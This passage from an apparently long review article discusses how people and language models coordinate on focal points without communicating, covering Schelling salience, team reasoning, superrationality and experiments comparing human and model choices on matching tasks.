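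A's complaint to the coach still applies, because the best rule for the pair is no use to a player whose partner does not follow it. Suppose a share t of possible partners reason as a team and choose Tianjin, while the rest choose by default. Tianjin then matches with probability t + 0.27(1 − t) and Lincoln with probability 0.42(1 − t), so Tianjin is the better choice if t exceeds 13 per cent. If the rest are instead at level 1 or above and all choose Lincoln, t must exceed 50 per cent. A player cannot work out from team reasoning which of these populations her partner comes from.

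Schelling defended using such clues on practical grounds. In Sugden's reading, he claimed that following salience already works for an individual, given how others actually behave, that it works better the more people do it, and that everyone gains if everyone does it. Sugden and Zamarron Hernandez (2006), in *Finding the key*, argue that Schelling's account contains a sound theory of how rational players coordinate, though not the kind of deductive system that classical game theory presupposes.

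Gilbert accepted that everyone would do well to follow the maxim "choose the salient option", but she denied that perfectly rational players must follow it merely because they are rational. Schelling's first claim does not conflict with this, since it relies on evidence about what people do, which she had excluded. Her argument does conflict with team reasoning, because she assumed that a rational player may not start from what would be best for the pair.

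### Players who reason identically

A player who knows that her partner reasons exactly as she does may be able to predict the partner's choice from her own. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter developed this idea for the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), a collection of his magazine columns, describes an experiment in which he wrote to twenty friends and asked them to play. Each friend made a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. If everyone cooperated, each would earn $57, and if everyone defected, each would earn $19.

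Hofstadter argued that if reasoning leads to an answer, every perfect reasoner must reach the same one. For example, two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without any contact. By this argument, the friends should have seen that they would either all cooperate and earn $57 each or all defect and earn $19 each, and should have chosen to cooperate. He called players superrational if they reason this way and know that the others do too. Fourny (2017) explains that such a player considers only the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same choice. Hofstadter's friends were not superrational, and fourteen defected, earning $43 each, while six cooperated, earning $15 each.

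Superrationality does not require one player's choice to influence another's. When a child first gets 49 for a sum, then checks it and changes her answer to 39, she also changes her estimate of what the other children wrote, even though their papers stay the same. Gilbert is right that neither player can bring about the other's choice, but this is not an objection to superrationality as long as both players really do reach their conclusions in the same way.

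Superrationality is very useful to two players who have to match. All 100 winning outcomes in the number game are on the diagonal, and a player who settles on 37 can be confident that an identical partner has too, even if neither knows why they chose it. But superrationality does not tell them which number to choose, because all 100 outcomes on the diagonal are equally good. In the prisoner's dilemma, one of the two diagonal outcomes is better than the other.

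The blog post *Is Selecting By Salience Rational?* restates Gilbert's objection for players who know that they make exactly the same judgements about salience. A rational player should choose the salient option only if she expects her partner to, and the same is true of her partner. Identical reasoning may therefore leave both players with no reason to prefer any option. If each then draws a number at random, they match one time in a hundred. To match reliably, they must also do the same thing when they have no reason to prefer an option, and they must start from the same information. For example, if both take the first option in a list, their lists must be in the same order.

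Copies of a language model meet these conditions only in part, because the software samples each copy's answer separately. If a model gives option j with probability pⱼ, two copies match with probability Σⱼ pⱼ². This probability is 1 only when the model always gives the same option. A model that understood its situation would therefore have reason to make its answer as predictable as possible, even if it had no reason to favour one option over another.

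### When identical players need to differ

Similarity between players is a handicap when they need to make different choices. Hofstadter imagines two friends with identical tastes in music on a night with two concerts. Each would like the other to go to the second-best concert and report back, but both insist on going to the best one. More reasoning can't help them split up, because any argument that persuades one friend to switch concerts also persuades the other.

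Identical players who need to choose differently can randomise. If two players choose independently, each picking option j with probability pⱼ, they differ with probability 1 − Σⱼ pⱼ². This is highest when all the options are equally likely, in which case they differ half the time with two options and two-thirds of the time with three. Hofstadter worked out a harder case, in which twenty people can each enter for a billion-dollar prize, but it is paid only if exactly one enters. If everyone reasons their way to the same definite decision, either nobody enters or all twenty do, and nobody wins. If each enters with probability 1/20, there is about a 38 per cent chance that exactly one does, so each person has nearly a 2 per cent chance of the prize.

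The other remedy is private information, which differs for each player. In *Focal Points and Payoff Information in Tacit Bargaining*, Isoni, Poulsen and colleagues (2017) point out that players who can describe themselves only as "me" and "other" have no way to coordinate on different strategies. In their experiment, players claimed discs on a table and earned nothing if both claimed the same disc. When each player had a base with one disc near it, both could follow the rule "take the disc closer to my base" and end up with different discs. Copies of a model with identical prompts have no such cue. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that several models did well at matching their own copies but badly at differing from them.

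### What each account predicts for a language model

Aharon and colleagues gave models three instructions that Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues had used with people: choose freely from a list ("pick"), guess what another participant would choose ("guess"), and try to match another participant's choice ("coordinate"). The accounts lead to different patterns across these instructions. In the table, a model's free choices over many trials split 42 / 31 / 27 among Lincoln, Washington and Tianjin, as people's did, and the partner is a copy of the same model. The first row is the null account, in which a model gives its default answer whatever the instruction.

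| Account | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answers only | 42 / 31 / 27 | 42 / 31 / 27 | 42 / 31 / 27 |
| Level-k or cognitive hierarchy, at level 1 or above | 42 / 31 / 27 | Lincoln | Lincoln |
| Team reasoning | 42 / 31 / 27 | Lincoln | Tianjin |
| Identical reasoners | 42 / 31 / 27 | Lincoln | the same option every time, but it could be any of them |

Lincoln appears in three rows under "guess" because the most common pick is the best guess about a partner who picks freely. An answer that changes between "pick" and "coordinate" is evidence against the null account, and one that changes between "guess" and "coordinate" is evidence against level-k reasoning. But if a model already picks Lincoln 98 per cent of the time, the two accounts predict nearly the same answers.

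Even a shift to Tianjin would not prove that a model had thought about its partner. The model may have learned from text about such games to choose the odd one out whenever a question mentions matching. That would also be a habit, though a more specific one than a default answer.

Experimenters can separate some of these possibilities by changing how the prompt describes the model's partner. The argument from identical reasoning applies only if the partner is a copy, so it gives a model no reason for confidence when the prompt describes the partner as a person. A level-1 player should switch to whatever that kind of partner is most likely to pick. The order of the options also matters, because Aharon and colleagues found that models rely on it more than people do. Two copies that always take the first of three options will match every time if they have the same list, but only a third of the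 time if the experimenter shuffles each list separately.

Asking two copies to give different answers is another useful test, particularly when a model has a strong default. Suppose it picks Lincoln 90 per cent of the time, and Washington and Tianjin 5 per cent each. Copies that keep to their defaults will differ in only 18.5 per cent of trials. Level-1 players will avoid Lincoln and choose between Washington and Tianjin at random, so they will differ half the time. Copies that recognise they are identical should give all three answers equally often, and will differ in two trials out of three.

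## What experiments with people found

Mehta and colleagues ran the comparison that Schelling had described only in general terms, asking two groups of people the same open questions. One group could answer however they liked. In the other, the researchers paired each person at random with an anonymous partner in the room and rewarded the pair for giving the same answer. Geurts (2015), in *Common salience*, lists the most common answers to four of the questions. The percentages fit groups of 88 people answering freely and 90 trying to match.

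| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match | Match rate, free | Match rate, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any flower | rose 35%, daffodil 14%, daisy 10%, tulip 9% | rose 67%, daisy 13%, daffodil 7% | 16% | 46% |
| Any colour | blue 39%, red 33%, green 13% | red 59%, blue 28% | 27% | 42% |
| Any year | 1971 8%, 1990 7%, 2000 7%, 1968 6% | 1990 61%, 2000 11%, 1969 6% | 2% | 38% |
| Any positive number | 7 11%, 2 10%, 10 6%, 1 5% | 1 40%, 7 14%, 10 13%, 2 11% | 3% | 20% |

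The match rate is the coordination index as a percentage. These figures count only the answers shown, so the true rates are a little higher.

People agreed much more often on all four questions when they were trying to match. For flowers, this was mostly because more people chose the existing favourite, but for numbers they moved to a different answer. Only four of the 88 people answering freely wrote 1, compared with 36 of the 90 who were trying to match. If the second group had also written whatever came to mind, about four of them would have written 1, so primary salience cannot explain why so many agreed on it. Geurts points out that players may not notice the feature they match on until they need one.

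The most common free answer to the year question, 1971, may have been a birth year. If the experiment took place in 1990, as the answers suggest, a nineteen-year-old student would have been born in about 1971. People think of their own birth year easily, but a stranger may be older or younger, so the current year, which everyone shares, is a better choice for matching.

The switch from blue to red is less certain. The share choosing red rose from 33 to 59 per cent, too large a rise to put down to chance. But blue led by only five people among the free answers, so red could easily have been the more popular colour in a different sample. People trying to match would then just have been choosing the favourite, as they did with the rose.

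These results are also the kind of evidence that Gilbert excluded from her argument about rational players. Someone who knew the results and had to match a member of the second group would have a good reason to write 1, because it would succeed 40 per cent of the time and any other number at most 14 per cent.

### Open questions and short lists

A later experiment supports the findings on flowers and numbers but not the one on colour. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2017), in *Coordination when there are restricted and unrestricted options*, asked 100 students at the University of East Anglia to try to match answers in sixteen categories. Each student answered half the questions with no list and half with a list of five options, in an order randomised for each student. With no list, the most common answers were again the rose and the number 1, but students chose blue more often than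 red.

Averaged over the sixteen questions, two students would have matched 45 per cent of the time without a list and 41 per cent when choosing from a list of five options. The researchers had expected the list to make matching more frequent. Matching was more frequent without a list for eleven of the questions, but only two of those differences, for fruits and sports, were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. For metals, matching was much more frequent with a list, from which most people chose gold.

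The researchers had filled the lists with the five most common answers from a pilot study. Even so, the most common answer with a list differed from the one without a list on half the questions. With a list, the favourite car manufacturer changed from Ford to Ferrari. The favourite also changed from London to Norwich, where the university is, and from the number 1 to 10. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues suggest that 1 does better without a list because it is the smallest positive number and there is no largest, whereas a short list has both a smallest and a largest number, and either might stand out.

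To find out why a list did not help, Hargreaves Heap and colleagues ran a second experiment in which people applied seven rules, such as choosing a favourite, the best-known option or the one least like the others. If everyone had followed the same rule, they would have matched more often with a list, and this was true of all seven rules. The researchers concluded that people use different rules when they have a list. Their estimates of how often people used each rule gave match rates close to the real ones, but only a marginal advantage for open questions, so the difference in rules explains the result only in part.

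A focal point depends on the form of the question, which matters when comparing experiments. People match on 1 when they can write any number, but they will not necessarily choose it from a list of five.

### Asking people to guess

Someone who writes 1 to match another player may believe that other people write 1 by default. Or she may think that "the smallest number" is a rule both players can find, whatever they would write by default. Comparing Mehta and colleagues' two groups cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that more people will write 1 when they are trying to match.

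Bardsley and colleagues added a "guess" instruction, which asked people to predict somebody else's free choice. A large difference between people's answers under "guess" and "coordinate" would count against cognitive hierarchy theory but not against team reasoning. They ran experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham, with fourteen questions in each. Aharon and colleagues later gave these questions to language models.

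One list used in Amsterdam was Mannheim, Berlin, Brussels, Lisbon and Madrid, of which only Mannheim is not a capital city. Gneezy and Rottenstreich report that 17 per cent of guesses were for Mannheim, slightly below the 20 per cent expected from random guessing, but 44 per cent of people chose it when they had to match. Beliefs about what others would pick by default do not easily explain this. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues mention a similar case, in which people chose glass from a list of diamond, emerald, sapphire and glass.

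One of the lists in Nottingham was Calais, Berlin, Paris, Prague and Rome, where Calais is the odd one out. Paris was guessed by 51 per cent and chosen by 61 per cent when the aim was to match. This ten-point rise is consistent with cognitive hierarchy theory, because a level-2 player expects some partners to have worked out that Paris is the favourite, which makes Paris an even better choice. The Nottingham preference for Florida over Ontario fits the same pattern.

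Both groups did better than random choice, which would produce a match 20 per cent of the time. In Amsterdam, 44 per cent chose Mannheim, so two people there would match at least 27 per cent of the time. In Nottingham, where 61 per cent chose Paris, the figure would be at least 41 per cent.

Bardsley and colleagues found strong support for team reasoning in one experiment and support for cognitive hierarchy theory in the other. Most people in each experiment had used the same way of finding a focal point. They took this as evidence that people can solve such problems "at a conceptual level above" either theory. In their view, people can recognise which kind of reasoning the situation calls for and expect others to recognise it too.

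The two experiments used different lists as well as different participants, so they cannot show that the Dutch and the English reason differently. A simpler explanation may be that both groups chose the most famous option if there was one, and otherwise looked for the odd one out. Paris may have been an obvious favourite among the Nottingham cities, while none of the four capitals on the Amsterdam list was clearly the most famous.

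### Famous options and odd ones out

Gneezy and Rottenstreich's experiments are evidence against that simple explanation. Business students in San Diego received $5 if they matched another person in the same session. Each student shuffled a set of cards showing the options, so nobody could rely on the order. There were four lists, each with two American presidents and one Chinese city, and between 58 and 89 students tried to match on each list.

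The researchers also tested whether people could identify the odd one out at all. They asked one student to choose the option that was different from the others, then paid other students $5 if they and a partner both chose that option. The table shows how many students chose the Chinese city under each instruction. The last column gives the normalised coordination index for the students who were trying to match. The index is about 1 for random choice and 3 for full agreement.

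| List | Pick | Guess | Coordinate | Find the different one | Index when matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buchanan, Pierce, Tianjin | 48% | 46% | 64% | 87% | 1.41 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Shanghai | 40% | 51% | 38% | 92% | 0.98 |
| Buchanan, Pierce, Shanghai | 71% | 76% | 74% | 94% | 1.75 |
| Lincoln, Washington, Tianjin | 27% | 16% | 22% | 80% | 1.03 |

When the list had two obscure presidents, students chose Tianjin, the odd one out, more often when they had to match than when they had to guess. When the list had Lincoln and Washington, four out of five identified Tianjin when told to look for a difference, but only 22 per cent chose it when they had to match. People who look for the odd one out whenever fame doesn't settle the choice should have chosen Tianjin here too, because neither president was a clear favourite.

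On this list, 40 per cent of the students chose Washington and 37 per cent chose Lincoln, so they matched about as often as if they had chosen at random. Team reasoning favours Tianjin and cognitive hierarchy theory favours Lincoln, so neither predicts this result. Cognitive hierarchy theory may have failed because the students' guesses were split, with only 49 per cent guessing Lincoln and 35 per cent guessing Washington. Students who tried to follow the most popular choice would therefore have disagreed about which one it was.

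Gneezy and Rottenstreich conclude that famous options distract people from looking for a rule that would work for both players. Another possibility is that some students noticed that Tianjin was different but doubted that their partners would choose it. That doubt would have been justified, since choosing Tianjin would have matched 22 per cent of partners, compared with 40 per cent for Washington. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

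Payoffs can distract people in a similar way. Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three equilibria, two of them interchangeable. For example, a match on either of the interchangeable options might pay each player 10, and a match on the third might pay 9. If both players choose the third option, they each get 9. If they aim for 10, they can't agree on which of the two options to choose, so they match half the time and get an average of 5. The third option is best for the pair, but people were less likely to reason as a team when the other two matches paid both players more. They were more likely to do so when the best option for the pair also divided the money more equally.

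Other evidence gives more support to team reasoning. It was the most common pattern in the games that Bardsley and Ule designed, though some of the behaviour remained unexplained. Harder games produced a few more of the choices expected from people responding to a random partner. Together, these experiments suggest that people can reason in both ways and that the options they are given affect which one they use. It is still hard to predict which they will use in a given game.

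### Rare features

An odd one out has the rarest kind of feature, one that no other option shares. Bacharach and Bernasconi (1997), in *The Variable Frame Theory of Focal Points*, tested Bacharach's theory in an experiment and confirmed most of its claims about coordination games. People weighed how rare a feature was against the chance that their partner would notice it, as the theory implies for the ten wooden blocks.

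The trade-off arises even when no feature picks out a single option. Suppose everyone notices three striped objects, and two other objects share a feature that is harder to see. Players who both choose at random from the striped objects match a third of the time. If players who see the less obvious feature choose at random from the pair instead, they match half the time when their partner has also seen it and never when their partner has not. Choosing from the pair is therefore better only if the partner has more than a two-thirds chance of noticing the feature.

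In a second experiment, Gneezy and Rottenstreich found a case that the theory does not explain well. They showed students pictures of three women and one man, and varied which of them were celebrities. Everyone could see that there was only one man, so he should have been an excellent focal point in every version. When nobody in the pictures was famous, 57 per cent of the students who were trying to match chose him. When only the man was famous, 90 per cent did. But when the women were famous and the man was not, only 25 per cent chose him, the same share as if they had picked at random.

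Gneezy and Rottenstreich explain that Bacharach assumed players often think of choosing somebody famous but do not think of choosing somebody who is not famous. With three famous women, choosing somebody famous gives only a one in three chance of a match, so players should still prefer the man. Students evidently noticed that he was a man, since 75 per cent chose him when asked to find the different person. Players can therefore notice a rare feature and still choose by fame instead.

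### What a change of answer can establish

If the groups are otherwise alike, a large difference between the "pick" and "coordinate" answers is strong evidence that people are not simply giving their default answers. Similar answers are much harder to interpret. On the list with Buchanan, Pierce and Shanghai, between 71 and 76 per cent chose Shanghai whether they were picking, guessing or trying to match. Shanghai is both the most famous option and the odd one out, so someone following either theory would choose it, and so would someone who ignored the partner. The Shanghai figures therefore don't show that students had stopped thinking about their partners, and students at the same laboratory did respond to the instruction to match when the city was Tianjin.

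Thinking about the partner does not always lead to more matches. When students saw pictures of four celebrities, one man and three women, 8 per cent picked the man when choosing freely and 6 per cent guessed that somebody else had picked him, but 35 per cent chose him when they had to match. Many of them must have been looking for a feature that set one picture apart. The normalised index for matching was nevertheless only 1.04, lower than the 1.44 for guesses, because the remaining students divided their choices among the three women. A researcher who looked only at the index would see almost no coordination and miss the shift towards the man.

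Totals for a group can also hide changes by individuals. On the list with Lincoln, Washington and Shanghai, students choosing freely split 30, 29 and 40 per cent, and those trying to match split 33, 29 and 38 per cent. Different students answered under each instruction, so the similar totals do not show that each person would have given the same answer under both. Some who liked Washington might have switched to Lincoln to match, and others might have done the reverse.

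The payments also make it harder to compare "pick" with "coordinate". Students in San Diego earned nothing for their free choices but could earn $5 by matching, so they may have thought harder about the options when matching just because of the money. A correct guess also paid $5, so guessing is a fairer comparison in this respect. But the students who guessed had just made a free choice from the same list. A student who has picked Lincoln may find it easier to imagine somebody else picking him, and may overestimate how many people would.

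## Language models on the questions put to people

Aharon and colleagues gave language models the 28 short lists that Bardsley and colleagues used in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The researchers tested more than 20 models, but their main analysis covers seven: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen, and OpenAI's GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B. All seven are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and the researchers could read their full written reasoning.

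Under each instruction, a model's 90 answers to a question consisted of 30 in each of three random orders.

### What the prompts told the models

Every option was shown with a score, usually 10 points. Under "pick", the model was told that it would earn the points for whatever it chose. Under "coordinate", it was told that its partner was another language model and that both would earn the points only if they chose the same object. Under "guess", its partner was again a language model, and it earned the points if it guessed what the partner chose.

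The partner was supposed to be a language model, so the human answers don't determine which answers are correct. A model that chose Florida because people in Nottingham tend to choose it would be making a mistake if other models tended to choose Colorado.

The "guess" prompt also differs from the human version. Bardsley and colleagues asked people to predict somebody's free choice. The prompt for models did not say what the partner was trying to do, so it could be read as describing a partner who was choosing freely or one who was also guessing. Two players who are each trying to guess the other's answer are in almost the same position as two players trying to match. The comparison between "guess" and "coordinate", which separates cognitive hierarchy theory from team reasoning in people, is therefore less informative for the models.

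### Agreement under each instruction

The table gives the normalised index, averaged over the questions in each set. Random choice averages 1, and full agreement on a list of five gives 5. The Llama and Qwen columns each combine the answers of all the models in that family.

| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
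| | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| | *Gain from pick to coordinate* | *0.73* | *0.22* | *0.15* |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |
| | *Gain from pick to coordinate* | *0.98* | *0.29* | *0.15* |

People who chose freely matched only slightly more often than chance would predict. On a list of five options, their index of 1.12 means that two people match 22 per cent of the time. This rose to 37 per cent when the Amsterdam participants had a reason to match. The Llama models already matched 40 per cent of the time when they had nothing to gain from it, and 45 per cent when instructed to match. For Qwen the figures were 35 and 38 per cent.

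The models' level of agreement often matches or exceeds people's, as Aharon and colleagues say, and they call the models' ability to coordinate without communicating remarkable. But the models' advantage is largest under "pick", where agreement isn't rewarded, and most of their agreement under "coordinate" is already present under "pick".

The models started from a higher level and so had less room to improve, but this does not explain the difference. In Amsterdam, people closed 19 per cent of the gap to full agreement, while Llama closed 7 per cent and Qwen 5 per cent. In Nottingham, people closed 26 per cent, Llama 10 per cent and Qwen 5 per cent.

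Llama's answers agreed less when it was guessing than when it was choosing freely, by about 0.2 in both sets, whereas people agreed more when guessing, especially in Nottingham. Llama's result is odd because a model that could tell which answer models of its kind favoured would guess that answer every time, which would raise agreement. The ambiguous prompt may be partly responsible, but the favourite should be just as good a guess if the partner is also guessing.

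Telling Llama and Qwen to match made them only slightly better at it on average. These averages could hide changes in the models' answers, or gains on some questions and losses on others.

### Choosing by position

Language models often favour an option because of its place in the list. Aharon and colleagues found that the models they tested often chose the first option.

Other researchers have found the same habit in tasks that don't involve matching. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) gave models up to 160 candidate answers and found that most models' choices clustered near the front of the list. The clustering continued when the researchers numbered the candidates in reverse, so the models were responding to the order of the text and not to low numbers. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports weaker position bias in larger models and in models told to think step by step,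 but it tested multiple-choice questions with correct answers that a model could reason its way to, and a pure coordination game has no correct answer.

Shuffling the options is the usual way to remove the effect of position, but three orders are too few to remove it. Imagine a model that always takes the first of five options. Two of its answers come from the same order one time in three, and then they are certain to match. Otherwise they match only if the two orders happen to begin with the same option, which has a 1 in 5 chance. The overall chance of a match is

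1/3 + (2/3 × 1/5) = 47 per cent,

which gives a normalised index of 2.33. This is higher than every figure for Llama and Qwen in the table except Llama's 2.50, although the imaginary model ignores what the options are. If the researchers had shuffled the list separately for every answer, the same model would have scored about 1.

The calculation assumes that all the models in a family saw the options in the same three orders. If each model had its own orders, the family's index would be lower. The actual models also did not always choose the first option, so position explains only part of their agreement, though possibly a large part. It would raise the index under all three instructions, including "pick".

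Position bias also makes the small gains uncertain. The imaginary model's index depends on whether the three orders for a question begin with the same option. If each instruction had its own random orders, the index could easily differ by 0.2 or 0.3 between "pick" and "coordinate", even averaged over 14 questions. The gains for Llama and Qwen were of similar size, between 0.15 and 0.29. A real model that relied less on position would vary less, but it is still hard to be confident that a gain of 0.15 reflects the instruction at all. The human gains are several times larger.

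Taking the first option may not be a mistake, though Aharon and colleagues call it a largely uninformative rule that people rarely use. Position is a label like any other, and Schelling's respondents seem to have used it when they converged on Jones after a tied ballot. The models' written reasoning often includes the strategic justification that another language model would probably take the first option. This is an appeal to secondary salience, and it is accurate. The rule fails only when the two players' lists are in different orders, which a careful player might consider, although nothing in the prompt suggests it.

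### Pairs from the same family and mixed pairs

Aharon and colleagues write in their main text that people clearly outperform the models in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". The table seems to contradict this. Llama scores 2.50 against 2.18 for people under "coordinate", and both model families score slightly higher than people under "guess". Qwen scores lower than people only under "coordinate", by 0.04.

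Most of the disagreement probably arises because the main text pools answers from all seven models, while the table, from the appendix, keeps each family separate. If the seven models contributed equally to the pool, about two pairs in three would consist of models from different families. If two families each matched internally 60 per cent of the time but never matched each other, a pool with equal numbers from both would match only 30 per cent of the time.

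The pool also includes GPT-oss, which the table leaves out and which may have done worse than the other two. According to another passage in the appendix, people still beat models from a single family in Nottingham under "guess" and "coordinate". That cannot be true of Llama, given its scores, but it may be true of GPT-oss.

Two Llama models match at least as often as two people do, but two models from different families may not. Models in the same family may share habits that other families lack, or they may reason from what stands out to them, which could differ between families. Either explanation would account for the difference between families, so the difference does not show which is correct.

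Mixing people's answers with a model's lowers agreement further. Aharon and colleagues drew samples of answers from people, from GPT-oss-120B and from the two together. Under "coordinate", the combined group's index was lower than the human index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham. Subtracting these differences from the human scores in the table gives a combined index of about 1.31 in both cities.

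That figure still includes pairs of people and pairs of models. If half the combined group was human, a quarter of its pairs were two people, a quarter were two copies of GPT-oss-120B, and half were one of each. In Nottingham, people matched each other at an index of 2.18, and the model's expected index with its own copies cannot be below 1. For the whole group to average 1.31, the mixed pairs must have had an index of at most 1.03, which is about what a person would get by choosing at random. The same calculation for Amsterdam gives at most 1.2.

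### Saturday night, Florida and 1979

Averages do not show which answers the models chose, but Aharon and colleagues discuss four of the Nottingham lists in detail, including the three on which the models did worst relative to people.

One of the lists is Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who chose freely favoured two of these times, but many chose the others. When asked to predict someone else's free choice or to match another player, people overwhelmingly chose Saturday night in both cases. This fits secondary salience, since someone who prefers Friday lunchtime can still expect other people to think of Saturday night.

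The models divided their answers between two options under nearly all the instructions and prompts. An even split between two options gives an index of 2.5, much better than people managed when choosing freely and much worse than full agreement on Saturday night. Primary salience could produce such a split, but thinking about the partner should have removed it, because a level-1 player always chooses the more popular option, even if it is only slightly more popular. The split may have been between models rather than within them, with different models each firmly favouring a different option. The models had learned the association with Saturday night, since nearly all of them chose it when a prompt told them to think like people from Nottingham.

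On the second list, which has four American states and Ontario, the index for people was 1.20 when they picked freely, 2.77 when they guessed another person's free choice, and 2.88 when they tried to match. Nearly all of the increase came with guessing, so Florida's success looks like secondary salience, as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

The models took the first option almost every time, so they chose neither Florida nor Ontario consistently when the order of the list changed. If they also did this when choosing freely, as their relatively high index under "pick" suggests, the first position had primary salience for them. It could have had secondary salience as well, since a model that expects its partner to take the first option has a reason to do the same. When a prompt recommended an option unlike the others, the models almost always chose Ontario, which shows that they could find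 the odd one out. Gneezy and Rottenstreich's students also showed a gap between noticing that Tianjin was different and choosing it to match.

On the list of years, 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, models often chose 1979. Their stated reason was that it is the only prime number of the five, which is true. This rule picks out exactly one year, so two players who both followed it would always match. The year 1979 therefore fits the definition of Schelling salience, at least for players who would both think of prime numbers.

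People would rarely choose 1979 from a list of dates because it is the only prime. In Bacharach's terms, the distinction between prime and composite numbers has very low availability for them, and they would much more easily notice that 2000 is far from the other years. The rules "take the only prime" and "take the year far from the rest" each lead to a single answer, so a player should prefer whichever rule the partner is more likely to think of. For a human partner, that is clearly the second rule, which gives 2000. For another language model the answer is less obvious, and 1979 may have been a reasonable choice. However, the stated reason may not be the real one, because a model could have chosen 1979 out of habit and produced the argument about primes afterwards.

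It is not entirely clear which year most people picked from this list. Aharon and colleagues first say that people mostly chose 2000 both when picking and when guessing, but then say that most people favoured 1981 when picking. They suggest that 1980 and 1981 were associated with events in Nottingham. Alternatively, the list may have contained participants' birth years, which seem to have influenced the free answers in Mehta and colleagues' experiment. Under either explanation, 1981 would have primary salience for some people, and 2000 would be the better guess about a stranger.

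A fourth list, of prizes, provides the clearest figures. The options were to win champagne, chocolate, money, nothing or a trophy.

| Instruction | Index for people | Index for models |
|---|---|---|
| Pick | 1.46 | 2.80 |
| Guess | 3.58 | 1.89 |
| Coordinate | 4.33 | 2.71 |

People's free choices were scattered, but when they had to match, so many chose money that two of them would have agreed 87 per cent of the time. The models mostly picked chocolate or money when choosing freely. Under "coordinate" their most common answer was chocolate, and they agreed slightly less often than before. Under "guess" their answers spread out and agreement fell by a third. The change in the index shows that the models responded to the "guess" instruction by giving clearly different answers from their free choices, but this didn't help them match.

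No obvious rule explains why chocolate stood out. A player trying to anticipate a partner of any kind would have had better reasons to choose money, the most useful prize, or "nothing", the odd one out.

### Which features people and models chose

To look for a pattern across all the questions, Aharon and colleagues had another language model, GPT-5.2, assign each option to one or more groups based on the four principles from Kraus and colleagues: uniqueness, uniqueness complement, centrality and extremeness. They then compared the groups that people chose from with those GPT-oss-120B chose from when set to reason at length.

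| | People | GPT-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Extremeness when picking or guessing; uniqueness complement when matching | Fairly even, with less use of uniqueness |
| Nottingham | All the principles except uniqueness complement | Mostly centrality |

The change in the Amsterdam participants' choices agrees with the earlier evidence for team reasoning. Mannheim, the odd one out among four capitals, fits uniqueness complement, and people turned to such options only when they had to match. One would look for a similar shift in a model, but GPT-oss-120B showed none on the Amsterdam questions, where its choices were spread across the groups.

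The model's preference for central options may explain some of its difficulty with the Nottingham questions. Central options are a good choice on a grid, where everybody can see the middle, but people choose Saturday night and money for reasons unrelated to the order of the list. Aharon and colleagues conclude that models depend on structural features such as centrality, while people use culture and context more flexibly.

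This conclusion depends heavily on how GPT-5.2 sorted the options, and the categories leave a lot of room for judgement. 1980 is the middle of the five years when they are put in order, but it is not halfway between 1978 and 2000. Aharon and colleagues at one point describe 2000 as central and unique, although its place at the end of the range would make it extreme. An option can also belong to several categories, so a choice of 2000 might count towards two or three principles, whatever the player's reason. A language model may classify options by structure where a person would notice their fame. The four categories don't include fame, which is Florida's main attraction.

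The profile also comes from a single model, and Llama and Qwen may not share its preference for centrality. That preference is hard to reconcile with a strong tendency to take the first option, since the first option in a shuffled list is no more likely to be central than any other. Different models may have relied on different features, or the same model may have used position on some lists and structure on others.

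### Newer models and newer tests

Aharon and colleagues also gave the lists to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are available only through their developers' services. They left these models out of the main analysis because the companies do not reveal the models' full reasoning. The appendix charts their scores without stating the figures or discussing them, so the paper does not compare in writing their gains from "pick" to "coordinate" with those of Llama and Qwen.

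*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) gives an example of how Gemini 3 Pro handles a similar problem. Two players, Alice and Bob, have to agree on a code without having met. Alice knows whether the blue or the red lever is correct and can send Bob either a circle or a square. The circle could mean blue and the square red, or the reverse, and both codes work equally well. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the levers and the signals alphabetically and matched them in order, so the circle meant blue. In its written reasoning, it called alphabetical order the most robust "Schelling point" because it does not depend on how a prompt presents the options.

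This is a better rule than "take the first" because shuffling does not affect it. On the Nottingham lists it would always pick Colorado, champagne and Friday lunchtime. Two models using it would always match each other, but they would never match a person who chose Florida, money or Saturday night. The example also shows that the model had learned the vocabulary of focal points, so it may have been applying a known solution rather than working one out from what it expected of its partner. One example cannot show how often Gemini 3 Pro reasons this way, or whether it would do so on a list of American states.

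The closest thing to a replication uses open questions instead of lists. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) modelled their experiment on Mehta and colleagues' and asked people and 16 language models to name, for example, any letter of the alphabet or any city. When matching earned no reward, all 16 models agreed with their own copies more often than people agreed with one another. When matching was rewarded, copies of the same model agreed 72 per cent of the time on average, compared with 31 per cent for people. Both people and models agreed more often when matching was rewarded.

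An open question has no first option, so position bias cannot have produced these results. They confirm that models share many default answers, and they are firmer evidence than the list results that an instruction to match can increase agreement. The Llama models matched only 45 to 50 per cent of the time on lists of five, even though a list rules out almost every answer that an open question allows. The gap between lists and open questions may have several causes, because the two experiments used different models and questions and the Llama figures combine three versions. But a printed list may itself make matching harder for a model, because the model can default to a position on the list. Short lists did not help people either in Hargreaves Heap and colleagues' experiment.

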